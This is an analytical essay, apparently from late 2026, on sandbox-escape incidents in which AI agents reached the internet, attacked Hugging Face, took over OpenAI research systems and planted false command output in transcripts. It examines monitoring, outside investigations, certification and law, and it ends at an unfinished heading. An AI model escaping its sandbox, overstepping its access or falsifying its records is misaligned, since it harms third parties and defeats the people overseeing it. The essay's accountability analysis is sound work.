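Anthropic has since built a monitor that checks each action before it runs. If the model tries to escape or unexpectedly gains internet access, the monitor blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. In Anthropic's tests, it reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents. AISI is also introducing monitoring that can flag or block actions during a test.

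An agent can take over the sandbox without being able to erase the records that testers keep outside it. But where a system observes an event matters as much as where it stores the record. A firewall outside the sandbox logs traffic that it handles itself. A harness also stores its transcript outside the sandbox, but it relies on the sandbox for the results of each command, which is how false entries got into the OpenAI transcripts. Testers should therefore compare transcripts with at least one record that does not depend on the sandbox's replies.

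They also need to keep both records for long enough. Anthropic could find the January attack in August only because it still had the transcript. If a tester deletes its network logs after 90 days, nobody can check older transcripts against them.

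## Who checks isolation claims now

OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each investigated their own incidents, mostly with records that they or their partners kept. Auditors call this a first-party check because the party that makes the claim also checks it. In a second-party check, a customer or partner checks the claim, as when Anthropic searched transcripts from environments that Irregular had built. In a third-party check, the checker is independent of both parties.

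Even a third-party check may leave an isolation claim untested, because outsiders may be doing any of three jobs:

- Investigating a model's behaviour means finding out what the agents did and why. It relies mainly on transcripts and on people who understand AI models.
- Auditing the infrastructure means finding out whether the boundary matches the claim. The auditor needs the network rules, the software versions and permission to attack the sandbox.
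- Confirming repairs means testing whether the changes made after an incident have closed the routes that failed. The checker has to examine the infrastructure again once the changes are in place.

An investigator can work out from transcripts that agents reached the internet through a package store and still not know whether the store's replacement has the same weakness.

### METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI

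The most detailed outside investigation so far concerned the models' behaviour. METR and OpenAI agreed to it on July 29, 2026, eight days after OpenAI announced the incident. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR did the work with Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, who was under contract to METR.

The investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices. According to METR, OpenAI invited them back twice, for two days each time, after they raised questions about the data. On the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Before the third visit ended, OpenAI had also supplied 1,196 transcripts that it found by searching for the name of the agents' message board. The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300 transcripts. METR substantially expanded and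 revised its report after each return visit, so its account would have been poorer if the investigation had ended on schedule.

The investigators also had a copy of the message board and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could ask for more data but could not retrieve it from OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not run the research model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack, so they could not replay its runs with altered evidence, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. OpenAI said it had deactivated that model and closed it to its own researchers too.

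METR took no fee, but OpenAI provided about $400,000 in credits to cover the cost of having AI models read the transcripts. OpenAI also raised the limit on their reading speed tenfold, to 400 million tokens a minute. Without the credits, three people could not have covered the material in six days.

OpenAI agreed at the outset that METR and Redwood could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise. OpenAI limited direct quotations from the models' reasoning to thirty, whereas METR's private report to the company had more than 100. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and METR changed some of its structure, emphasis and tone in response.

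The investigation covered seven questions about the period from June 26 to July 13. Six resembled questions that METR had published the day before the agreement, as a proposal for investigating such incidents. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the benchmark had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The question was reasonable, but a "yes" would move some of the blame away from OpenAI's models.

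The exclusions matter more to anyone interested in isolation. METR lists these subjects as out of scope:

- the message boards that agents had used during training since May
- the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own research systems after July 13
- the extent of the security breach and the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards
- the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and of its planned repairs

METR did not audit the rebuilt sandbox, so its report is not evidence that the new boundary holds. It also took OpenAI's word for some facts about the infrastructure. For instance, OpenAI said it chose June 26 as the starting date because a model first gained administrator control of the package store that day. METR had no mandate to check that explanation.

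### CrowdStrike and OpenAI's own review

OpenAI's investigation covered much of what METR's investigation left out. Three days after announcing the incident, OpenAI said it was working with external advisers and under the oversight of its Safety and Security Committee, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). OpenAI published the resulting technical report on August 26, the same day METR published its own.

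One of the advisers was the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike. MLex's *OpenAI issues technical report on Hugging Face hack* (2026) says that OpenAI worked with "advisor CrowdStrike" and lists METR and Redwood separately as third-party investigators. CrowdStrike was helping the company whose systems had failed, so its work was part of OpenAI's first-party check. No separate CrowdStrike report on the incident appears to be public, so outsiders can't tell what infrastructure it examined, how thoroughly it did so, what it recommended, or whether OpenAI followed its advice.

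METR's report appeared on the forum LessWrong as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, and some commenters objected to the terms of the investigation. One thought the team was far too small and the scope far too narrow, given that agents had taken over parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure. Another argued that no other industry would call such a report independent, since OpenAI could redact it and decide whether to invite METR again. That commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access given to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States. Others replied that OpenAI had let the investigators return twice, and that the report was much better than OpenAI's account alone.

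The criticism of the scope is hard to answer, but the criticism of OpenAI's editorial control is weaker than it looks, because METR published findings that were awkward for the company. For example, METR found that some transcripts contained false command output, which gave readers their only reason to question OpenAI's statement about tampering.

### The reviews of Anthropic and AISI

In September 2026 Anthropic announced an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of all four incidents in Irregular's environments. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees can give it confidential information. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks it needs. These terms are more generous than OpenAI's in time and scope. But an audit of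 the infrastructure would also need Irregular's settings and network logs, because Irregular built the environments.

No report from this investigation appears to be public as of early December 2026. Two other METR publications about Anthropic are easy to mistake for one. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal version of that report, and METR calls the review relatively lightweight. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research.

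No METR review of AISI's incident appears to be public either. METR would not be a complete outsider in such a review, because it names AISI among its partners. The published checks on AISI's account come from the developers whose models it tested. Anthropic had not yet assessed how Mythos 5 behaved in AISI's test when it announced its agreement with METR in September, but it published an assessment in October. OpenAI says that AISI told it about the out-of-scope behaviour on August 3, six days after AISI's staff had stopped the runs. OpenAI also says that the task prompt identified the networks that were in scope and named several systems that were not. A developer can supply such details, but it also has an interest in how readers divide the blame between its model and the tester.

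The table lists who has examined what, as far as published accounts show.

| Case | Models' behaviour | Infrastructure | Repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI; METR and Redwood for part of the incident | OpenAI, possibly with CrowdStrike's help | OpenAI |
| Anthropic and Irregular | Anthropic; METR's report has yet to appear | Anthropic and Irregular | Anthropic and Irregular |
| AISI | AISI; Anthropic, in its October assessment; OpenAI | AISI | AISI |

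### Evaluators inside the companies

Both developers have since given outsiders longer-term access. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and that Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive findings. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early discussions with Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents attacked.

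OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. The first assessments focus on model alignment and on safeguards during training and internal use. Apollo will place six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful actions), and also expects to test the company's monitoring.

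The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators. Each evaluator gets the access OpenAI considers necessary for an agreed subject. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

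Any infrastructure auditor would get much of its evidence from talking to engineers, and Apollo's terms set rules for publishing such evidence. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI may ask for redactions to protect confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

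None of the assessments OpenAI has described is an audit of its rebuilt test environment. They could still produce useful evidence about it, because an evaluator studying a training run may find that an agent has reached something it shouldn't. An outsider can also test a company's defences directly. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal agent-monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. A similar attack on the sandboxes would come much closer to checking an isolation claim than reading transcripts does.

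### How independent the reviewers are

Anthropic says that an evaluator should not hold shares in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially or operationally. METR largely meets the financial conditions. It is funded by donations, and its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments. Operational independence is harder because METR needs the companies' unreleased models, computing credits and internal records. It has evaluated models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without the companies' involvement. This is possible when a developer publishes a model's weights, but nobody can examine a private sandbox without the developer's involvement.

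Access by invitation lets the company choose which incident outsiders see and for how long. It may also affect what they write. METR says in a footnote to its OpenAI report that its work relies on strong relationships with companies. It knew its investigation might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. It says this influenced some judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but it stands by its substantive claims.

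This admission is unusually frank, and the concern behind it is more than self-interest. If a harsh report led every developer to keep investigators out, the public would learn less about the next incident. But the same reasoning could justify softening any report, and readers can't tell how much it changed this one. A reviewer whom the company could not turn away would not have to worry about losing access over a harsh report.

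Developers' control over METR's texts has varied a good deal during 2026. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR (2026) published in June about GPT-5.6 Sol. In September, Anthropic could review and edit METR's (2026) summary assessment of Mythos 5.1, but METR had to approve the final text. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues, but let it appear without redactions. In November, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative about the speed of AI research.

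METR could reveal that last set of redactions, and it published a table of which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know that the conclusions rest largely on evidence they can't see. A company has good security reasons to hide the details of its network, so for an isolation claim, the right to disclose gaps may matter more than a promise of few redactions.

METR has said that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research centre, Constellation, with some of those employees. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes this statement and argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic, because an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff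 and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has.

METR discloses these ties, and its policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and report the rest. The ties don't show that any particular finding is wrong. Readers who know about them can be more careful, but disclosure doesn't provide a second opinion from someone without the ties.

Reviewers may also share tools. AISI has helped METR, Apollo Research and CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, to adopt its sandboxing software. Sharing software helps because more users find more bugs, and a reviewer who knows the system will spot a wrong setting sooner. But reviewers who use the same software may miss the same problems, and then a second review adds little. At least one reviewer of a sandbox should therefore come from outside the group that uses its software.

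### Whether anyone else could do the work

The main defence of the present reviewers is that few others could do their work. Outsiders would have needed OpenAI's cooperation to read the transcripts, and if they knew little about AI agents, they might not have recognised that some of the command output was false. People with the right skills tend to know one another, and many have worked with or for the developers. Excluding everyone with such ties might leave only investigators who could easily miss important evidence.

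In an older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people talk about "verifying" and "auditing" in ways the science doesn't yet support. She points out that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. Cotra was writing in a personal capacity, a month after the OpenAI report.

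Both arguments are much stronger for investigating a model's behaviour than for checking its sandbox. It is difficult to establish whether Mythos 5 believed its environment was simulated, but not whether a machine in Irregular's environment could open a public web page. Many security firms have long experience of reading network rules, attacking virtual machines and checking that a client has repaired a flaw, and most of them have no connection with Constellation. They would need help understanding what AI agents might attempt, which METR or AISI could provide. So the shortage of experts explains why the same few organisations investigate models, but not why no outside audit of the rebuilt infrastructure has appeared.

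An outside auditor still needs the company's permission to access its systems. After OpenAI's incident, METR called for companies to log such incidents systematically and for independent researchers to investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). The proposal focuses on the "motives" behind a model's misbehaviour and their origins. A similar proposal for isolation would also have independent researchers test the environment's boundary before the company declares it repaired.

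### Who checks the evaluators

Two of the three cases occurred in the test environments of Irregular and AISI, evaluators that look for dangers in other organisations' models. Evaluators hold access keys to unreleased models and often run those models with safeguards off, so a weak boundary at an evaluator can do as much harm as one at a developer.

METR, itself an evaluator, has made ordinary security mistakes. In March, a thief stole one of its access keys through a researcher's personal cloud computer. The researcher had put an AI-written program on the computer behind a login page, and a flaw in the program silently turned the login off. The machine held only a key for public models, but METR had not been monitoring the machine as part of its own systems.

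In May, attackers began using AI agents to look for weaknesses in METR's public systems, possibly to gain access to the most advanced AI models. During the same period, METR accidentally exposed a way to query a database through its public transcript viewer. The database was supposed to hold only data from non-sensitive models, but some sensitive data had got into it by mistake. An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw, and METR paid a reward. The attackers had interacted with the same part of the system, but METR found no sign that they noticed the flaw or took any private data.

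METR's outside security consultant, Calif, confirmed METR's findings on the March theft and later ran more test attacks. METR also holds a SOC 2 Type I certification, which covers the design of an organisation's security controls on a given date, not how well they work over time. These checks mainly concern keeping out intruders and protecting confidential data, so an evaluator could pass all of them and still run a test whose agents can reach the internet.

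Developers now do some of the checking of the evaluators they work with. Anthropic's August rules for outside evaluators are the clearest example. But when an evaluator verifies its own configuration, as Anthropic asks, that is still a first-party check. It becomes a second-party check only if Anthropic reads the settings or tries the forbidden connections itself. Anthropic's experience with Irregular is a good reason to do so, because both companies relied on a shared understanding that turned out to be wrong.

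Anthropic sets security conditions for the organisations that assess it, and it can deny access to its models to any that fail to meet them. The conditions are sensible, but a developer could use similar ones to exclude an evaluator whose findings it disliked. METR also shared its account of its own security incidents with several AI companies before publishing it, and made some minor wording changes after their feedback.

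A check by someone other than a developer would avoid this problem, and evaluators could arrange one without much difficulty. Testing whether a sandbox can reach the internet or another sandbox doesn't require an unreleased model, since a person can try the connections from a command line. AISI or Irregular could invite a security firm to do this without any developer's permission, then publish what the firm tested, when, and what it found.

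## Who is entitled to certify isolation

Anyone can inspect a sandbox and publish an opinion about it. A certificate is a formal statement, by a body with recognised authority, that something meets a stated standard. An opinion becomes a certificate under five conditions:

- A published standard sets out the requirements, so that two assessors who examine the same environment should reach the same result.
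- The assessor is competent and does not gain from a particular result.
- An accreditation body, which is separate from the assessor, checks the assessor's competence and can withdraw its approval.
- The assessor can get the evidence. For a test environment, this means the network rules, software versions and logs, along with permission to attack the boundary.
- Failure has a consequence, such as losing a contract or having to stop testing.

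METR's investigation at OpenAI met only some of these conditions. METR had no published standard to apply, no accreditation body had approved it for the task, and OpenAI decided what METR could see. Its report is a valuable expert opinion, and a thorough technical audit of a sandbox would have the same status today.

### Existing schemes certify other things

As of early December 2026, no body appears to certify AI test environments against a published isolation standard, although several schemes could be mistaken for doing so.

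The best-known AI standard is ISO/IEC 42001. According to the think tank CEPA, two international standards bodies published it in December 2023, and private certification bodies audit companies against it. A second standard, from 2025, sets requirements for these certification bodies, which national authorities accredit. The UK's accreditation service approved the British Standards Institution in January 2026. But ISO/IEC 42001 covers management, requiring a company to assign responsibility, assess risks, document decisions and respond to problems. A company could do all of this conscientiously and still have a test machine connected to the internet.

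AIUC-1 is a private certificate for AI agents. Sensiba, an accounting firm that offers AIUC-1 audits, says an accredited auditor must review the agent's code, configuration and logs, and that the agent must face thousands of hostile prompts. Such evidence is close to what an isolation audit would need, but the certificate covers agents that businesses deploy, not the environments where developers test unreleased models.

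Other schemes approve the assessors. *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms* (Tarre, 2026) reports that in August the security industry body CREST began accrediting firms that test the security of AI applications. In June, the US accreditation body ANAB approved a laboratory run by the chip maker Nvidia to inspect robots and other physical AI systems built with Nvidia's own safety tools (ANAB, 2026). Accreditation can therefore show that a laboratory is competent without making it independent of the manufacturer.

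Even schemes for isolated environments do not cover the isolation of AI models under test. AMTSO (2026), an anti-malware testing association, has a framework for scoring sandboxes, but these are products that run suspicious files to find out whether the files are malicious. In July, the US standards agency NIST opened a "sequestered" testbed for AI models. It is sequestered to keep the test data out of models' training data, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026). ASD's November guidance covers isolating AI models under test, but it is advice to testers, not a certification scheme.

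The first thing missing is therefore a standard. Frontier Model Forum (2025) told NIST that standards for testing general-purpose models are hard to write because nobody can list in advance everything such a model might do. A program that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays, by contrast, has a narrow range of inputs and outputs, so its risks are easy to specify. The Forum also asked NIST to distinguish testing during development from conformity assessment, which checks a system against set requirements. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) similarly distinguishes evaluating a model from assessing a system's conformity.

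In this respect a sandbox is more like the X-ray program than like the model inside it. Its designers can list the connections it should allow and forbid all others, but they can't list every method an agent might use to make a forbidden connection. A standard for sandboxes could therefore specify the boundary precisely now and state the agent's assumed ability separately, without waiting for a settled science of model evaluation.

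### Common Criteria, step by step

Governments have certified the security of computer products for decades. Their main international scheme, Common Criteria, works in four steps.

1. A government agency or a group of users writes a protection profile for a type of product, such as firewalls. The profile lists the threats, the assumptions about the product's surroundings and the security requirements.
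2. A developer writes a security target for one product. This document identifies the exact version and configuration, and explains how the product meets the requirements.
3. A licensed laboratory, which the developer pays, examines the design, repeats some of the developer's tests and tries to attack the product.
4. A national certification body reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. Countries that have joined a mutual recognition agreement accept one another's certificates, within limits.

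A security target contains much of what an isolation claim should, including the trusted components and the assumptions. The laboratory also states how strong an attacker it considered, rating each attack by the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment it would need. The attacker's strength corresponds to the ability A in an isolation claim, but the ratings assume human attackers. An attack that needs a rare expert for several months gets a high rating, but hundreds of copies of a capable model might carry it out in a day.

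A certificate means only that a product met the requirements of a particular profile, under that profile's assumptions. Microsoft's Windows 2000 received one in 2002 under a profile that assumed users were well managed and not hostile. The certificate was accurate, but it gave little assurance against a determined attacker.

The profile closest to an isolation standard was for separation kernels, which Rushby proposed in 1981. A separation kernel divides one computer into compartments that behave like separate machines, and it allows only listed flows between them. The US government published the profile in 2007, and a version of the operating system INTEGRITY-178B, running on one particular processor card, earned a certificate in 2008. US authorities withdrew the profile in 2011, explaining that meeting it did not by itself give enough confidence that information would be safe once the kernel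 became part of a larger system.

Critics of Common Criteria often object that it certifies a fixed configuration. If the owner changes the processor or installs an update, the certificate no longer describes the product in use. The scheme has a shorter procedure for small changes, but large ones require a new evaluation. When researchers publish a flaw, the owner may have to choose between installing the patch and keeping the certified version. For an AI sandbox, keeping the flawed version would be reckless, since OpenAI's agents took control of a machine on July 19 through a flaw that had only recently become public.

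A second problem is that a hypervisor's certificate relies on assumptions about its surroundings and doesn't cover the network that the customer connects it to. If Irregular had run its tests on a certified hypervisor, the machines would still have been online and the certificate would still have been valid. A useful certificate for AI tests would have to cover the whole environment as installed. It would also have to cover the operator's procedure for changes, so that a repaired flaw or a new firewall rule triggers a fresh check of the affected part rather than the whole environment.

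### Lessons from nuclear, chemical and health-care rules

Certification also needs institutions that can make organisations comply. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organisation RAND, compares US security rules in several fields, including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It identifies four elements of a working regime: leadership with enough authority and staff, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance, and enforcement. Where one of these is weak, fewer organisations comply.

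A body that certifies isolation needs both the legal authority to enforce its standards and enough staff to use that authority. The industry body for the US electricity grid relied on voluntary compliance for years, and some companies did not fully follow its standards until a 2005 law allowed it to impose penalties. The US health department has legal power over the more than one million organisations covered by HIPAA, the US law on medical privacy, but too few people to use it. Its investigative staff shrank by 30% between 2010 and 2023, and at one point numbered only 60, while complaints rose. A certifier of AI test environments would have far fewer organisations to inspect, because few developers and evaluators run unreleased frontier models, so a small staff of specialists might be enough.

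Requirements can prescribe a method or an outcome. The rules for chemical sites set 18 outcomes and let each site choose how to achieve them. Mitch and colleagues give the example of a university building that stores dangerous chemicals, where controlling the doors makes more sense than fencing the whole campus. Isolation probably needs both kinds of requirement. "Block all outgoing traffic by default" is a method that almost any test can adopt and any inspector can check. But cyber ranges differ so much that a standard also needs an outcome, such as "no path to the internet except those listed". Somebody has to keep both kinds up to date. An independent review found that the government had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for chemical sites in more than ten years.

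The evidence is clearest on verification. In the early years of HIPAA, the health department relied mainly on organisations' self-assessments. When it began auditing a sample, it found that many lacked basic protections for electronic records. The Department of Defense likewise relied on contractors to declare that they met its cybersecurity rules, but audits in 2019 found that contractors were not consistently applying the required controls. The department now requires many of them to pass an independent assessment before they can win a contract.

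Enforcement may involve penalties, loss of a benefit or bad publicity. Nuclear operators need a licence, which gives their regulator strong power over them. But legal authority can lapse, and the agency responsible for the chemical rules has been unable to enforce them since Congress let them expire in 2023.

The RAND study also sketches regimes for AI developers. It rates government-enforced standards high for both security and likely compliance, but expects them to burden companies most. Under industry-led certification, a developer would register its model and submit to an outside audit, a committee would review the result, and a public register would list those that passed. The study rates this option medium-low for both security and likely compliance because joining would be voluntary. These ratings are judgements, since the researchers lacked the data to establish which past regimes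 produced the best security. The study also focuses more on the theft and misuse of AI systems than on containing a model under test.

### What the law allows now

No US federal agency has a clear mandate to inspect a developer's sandbox. CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, works by agreement with developers. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) describes the agreements CAISI signed in May with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. They allow CAISI to test the companies' models before and after release, sometimes in classified environments and with safeguards reduced. CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations when it signed them. The agreements cover model evaluation and related research, and companies decide whether to act on the results. CAISI could learn a great deal about what a sandbox has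 to withstand without examining any developer's sandbox.

A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) notes that the order disclaims any licensing requirement, but argues that the government's actions since amount to one. But access this close to release comes too late to check a sandbox in which a developer has already been testing the model for months.

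The European Commission has stronger powers. Under the EU's AI Act, it can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of the most capable models must test them, report serious incidents and protect them against cyberattacks. But the Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. It is therefore unclear how far the Commission could go in examining a sandbox for an unreleased model. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, adds detail. Signatories agree to use outside evaluators in many cases and to report serious cybersecurity breaches within days. The code's security measures mainly protect a model's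 weights, so it isn't an isolation standard either.

California's frontier AI law relies on disclosure. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires a large developer to publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risk, including its use of outside assessors. When the developer releases a new model, it must report the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A developer could presumably meet that requirement by reporting that none did. An earlier version of the bill required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed them to address opponents' concerns, according to an analysis for the California Assembly.

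The law also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, but OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face does not appear to have been one. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says this is because the law covers only incidents that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm, and because it excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The first reason holds for most of the law's definition of a critical safety incident. The law defines a catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

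The second reason is weaker. The exclusion applies only to incidents in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, and only if the evaluation was designed to bring out that behaviour. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, but some agents also tried to falsify their transcripts. A lawyer could argue that these attempts were reportable, but would also have to show that they demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". The law is a poor substitute for inspection if it is this unclear how it applies to the best-known sandbox escape.

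New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. An earlier version required a yearly independent audit and publication of a summary, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). According to the National Law Review, that version also treated a critical failure of technical controls as a safety incident, and such a failure might have included a broken sandbox. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final text in March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the final text adopts some of California's key definitions. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the two states' requirements for frameworks and transparency reports as identical, which suggests that New York dropped the yearly audit.

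New York has more institutions than California to build on. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, and IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* puts the maximum fines at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee developers, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes its power to make and enforce rules as broad. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit in November.

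Hochul also announced a research centre at Binghamton University that will independently evaluate advanced AI systems and help the office review developers' safety frameworks. The state hopes to gather more than 80 researchers there, according to 張 (2026), in *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查*. If the office's rulemaking power covers test environments, New York could combine a standard, technical assessors and fines, though it has not announced a plan to do so.

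### Demanding the evidence afterwards

With no certificates to rely on, politicians and prosecutors have tried to check isolation claims after those claims failed. On August 10, 2026, US Representative Greg Casar led a letter asking Anthropic for the logs of its three incidents and answers to a list of questions. Anthropic replied two weeks later but did not provide the logs. In a second letter, Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient and set a deadline of September 15.

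Several of his questions are ones an auditor would ask. He asked how often in the past year a model used inside Anthropic had acted outside its authorised container, and which internal systems a compromised model could reach. He asked whether anyone had collected network logs from the test environments and who was responsible for reading them. He also asked which period and types of test the 141,006 searched runs covered, and whether Anthropic could now confirm that there were only three incidents. That confirmation would have been wrong, because a fourth incident had taken place in January.

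Anthropic also assured Casar that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the behaviour. He answered that "no one outside Anthropic can evaluate" this while the company withholds the logs. The criticism is fair, although publishing the complete logs could expose the victims' data and details useful to attackers. Anthropic could have let a confidential reviewer read them instead. Casar couldn't compel the company to do either, because an individual member of Congress can't issue a subpoena.

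State attorneys general can certify isolation. A coalition of them demanded more transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California went further and sued OpenAI in San Francisco on November 16. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* treats OpenAI's description of its sandboxes as a statement that can be legally misleading. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public that its test environments could keep models from breaking out and causing damage, but went ahead with tests despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate.

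California is suing OpenAI under state laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that the state wants a judge to order changes and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from practices the state calls risky, according to Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published.

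The complaint alleges that OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. An agent can be out of control without leaving its sandbox, so this is not necessarily a count of escapes. The state also alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI can contest these allegations.

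A lawsuit has two features that a certificate needs, since a court can compel a company to produce evidence and can punish a false claim. A court could, for example, examine the records of how OpenAI learned of its loss of control. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims that it learned only when Hugging Face informed it, whereas OpenAI's technical report describes the company's own security alert on July 19. But a court acts after the damage, may take years, and decides whether a company broke the law, so a ruling that OpenAI misled the public in July would not establish whether its rebuilt sandbox works.

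### Five possible certifiers

The table compares the position of each candidate today, before any new law or standard.

| Candidate | Access to the evidence | Independence from the tester | What it can do after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Full for its own systems, partial for a partner's | None for its own tests | Stop its tests, or deny a partner its models |
| Evaluator | By invitation | Partial; none for its own tests | Publish what its agreement allows |
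| Government institute | By agreement | Good, unless it ran the test | Little under voluntary agreements |
| Accredited private auditor | By contract | The tester is its customer | Refuse or withdraw a certificate |
| Insurer | As a condition of cover | It shares part of the loss | Raise the price or refuse cover |

#### The developer

Configurations change constantly, and a certificate helps only if it describes the environment on the day of the test. The developer can issue the most up-to-date certificate because it sees those changes earlier and more completely than anyone else. It may also have to answer legally for what it certifies, since California forbids large developers to make materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk.

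Experience with HIPAA and defence contractors is evidence against relying on developers' own declarations. A developer can also be sincerely wrong, as Anthropic was about Irregular's machines, and California's ban on false statements exempts those made reasonably and in good faith. Supporters can reply that declarations work together with audits, because a signed declaration before each test, with the results of the connection checks attached, would give an auditor something specific to confirm or refute. That is a good reason to require declarations, but not to treat them as certification.

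#### The evaluator

Evaluators such as METR, Irregular and AISI should judge whether a boundary is strong enough, the argument goes, because they have the relevant expertise. An assessor has to anticipate what a capable agent might try. Few people have watched such agents for long, and many of those people work for evaluators.

Understanding agents and securing networks are different skills, as the failures at Irregular and AISI showed. Evaluators also depend on developers for access and would often be assessing a customer, a partner or a competitor. They could instead limit themselves to writing and updating the part of the standard that describes what the agent is assumed to be able to do, while others inspect the boundary. This would use the knowledge that only evaluators have, without anyone certifying their own sandbox.

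#### The government institute

A public body can claim authority on three grounds:

1. Strangers bear much of the risk of a failed boundary, as Hugging Face did, and they have no contract with the tester.
2. A public authority can act for people who have no contract, and it can handle secrets that a company would not show to a competitor or publish.
3. AISI and CAISI already test unreleased models and employ people who understand them.

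The objection is that both institutes have limited power because they depend on companies' cooperation, and that AISI left its own test open to the internet in July. If AISI had been the certifier then, it would have been certifying other environments while its own failed. It could also lack the staff to inspect every environment regularly, a problem the US health department had with its own inspections.

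A government can be in charge of inspections without carrying them out. Under Common Criteria, public bodies approve the laboratories and sign the certificates, and the laboratories do most of the evaluation. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, already runs the programme that accredits the American laboratories and could adapt it to AI test environments. An institute that runs its own tests would then need the same outside inspection as everybody else, which would also answer the complaint about AISI's record.

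#### The accredited private auditor

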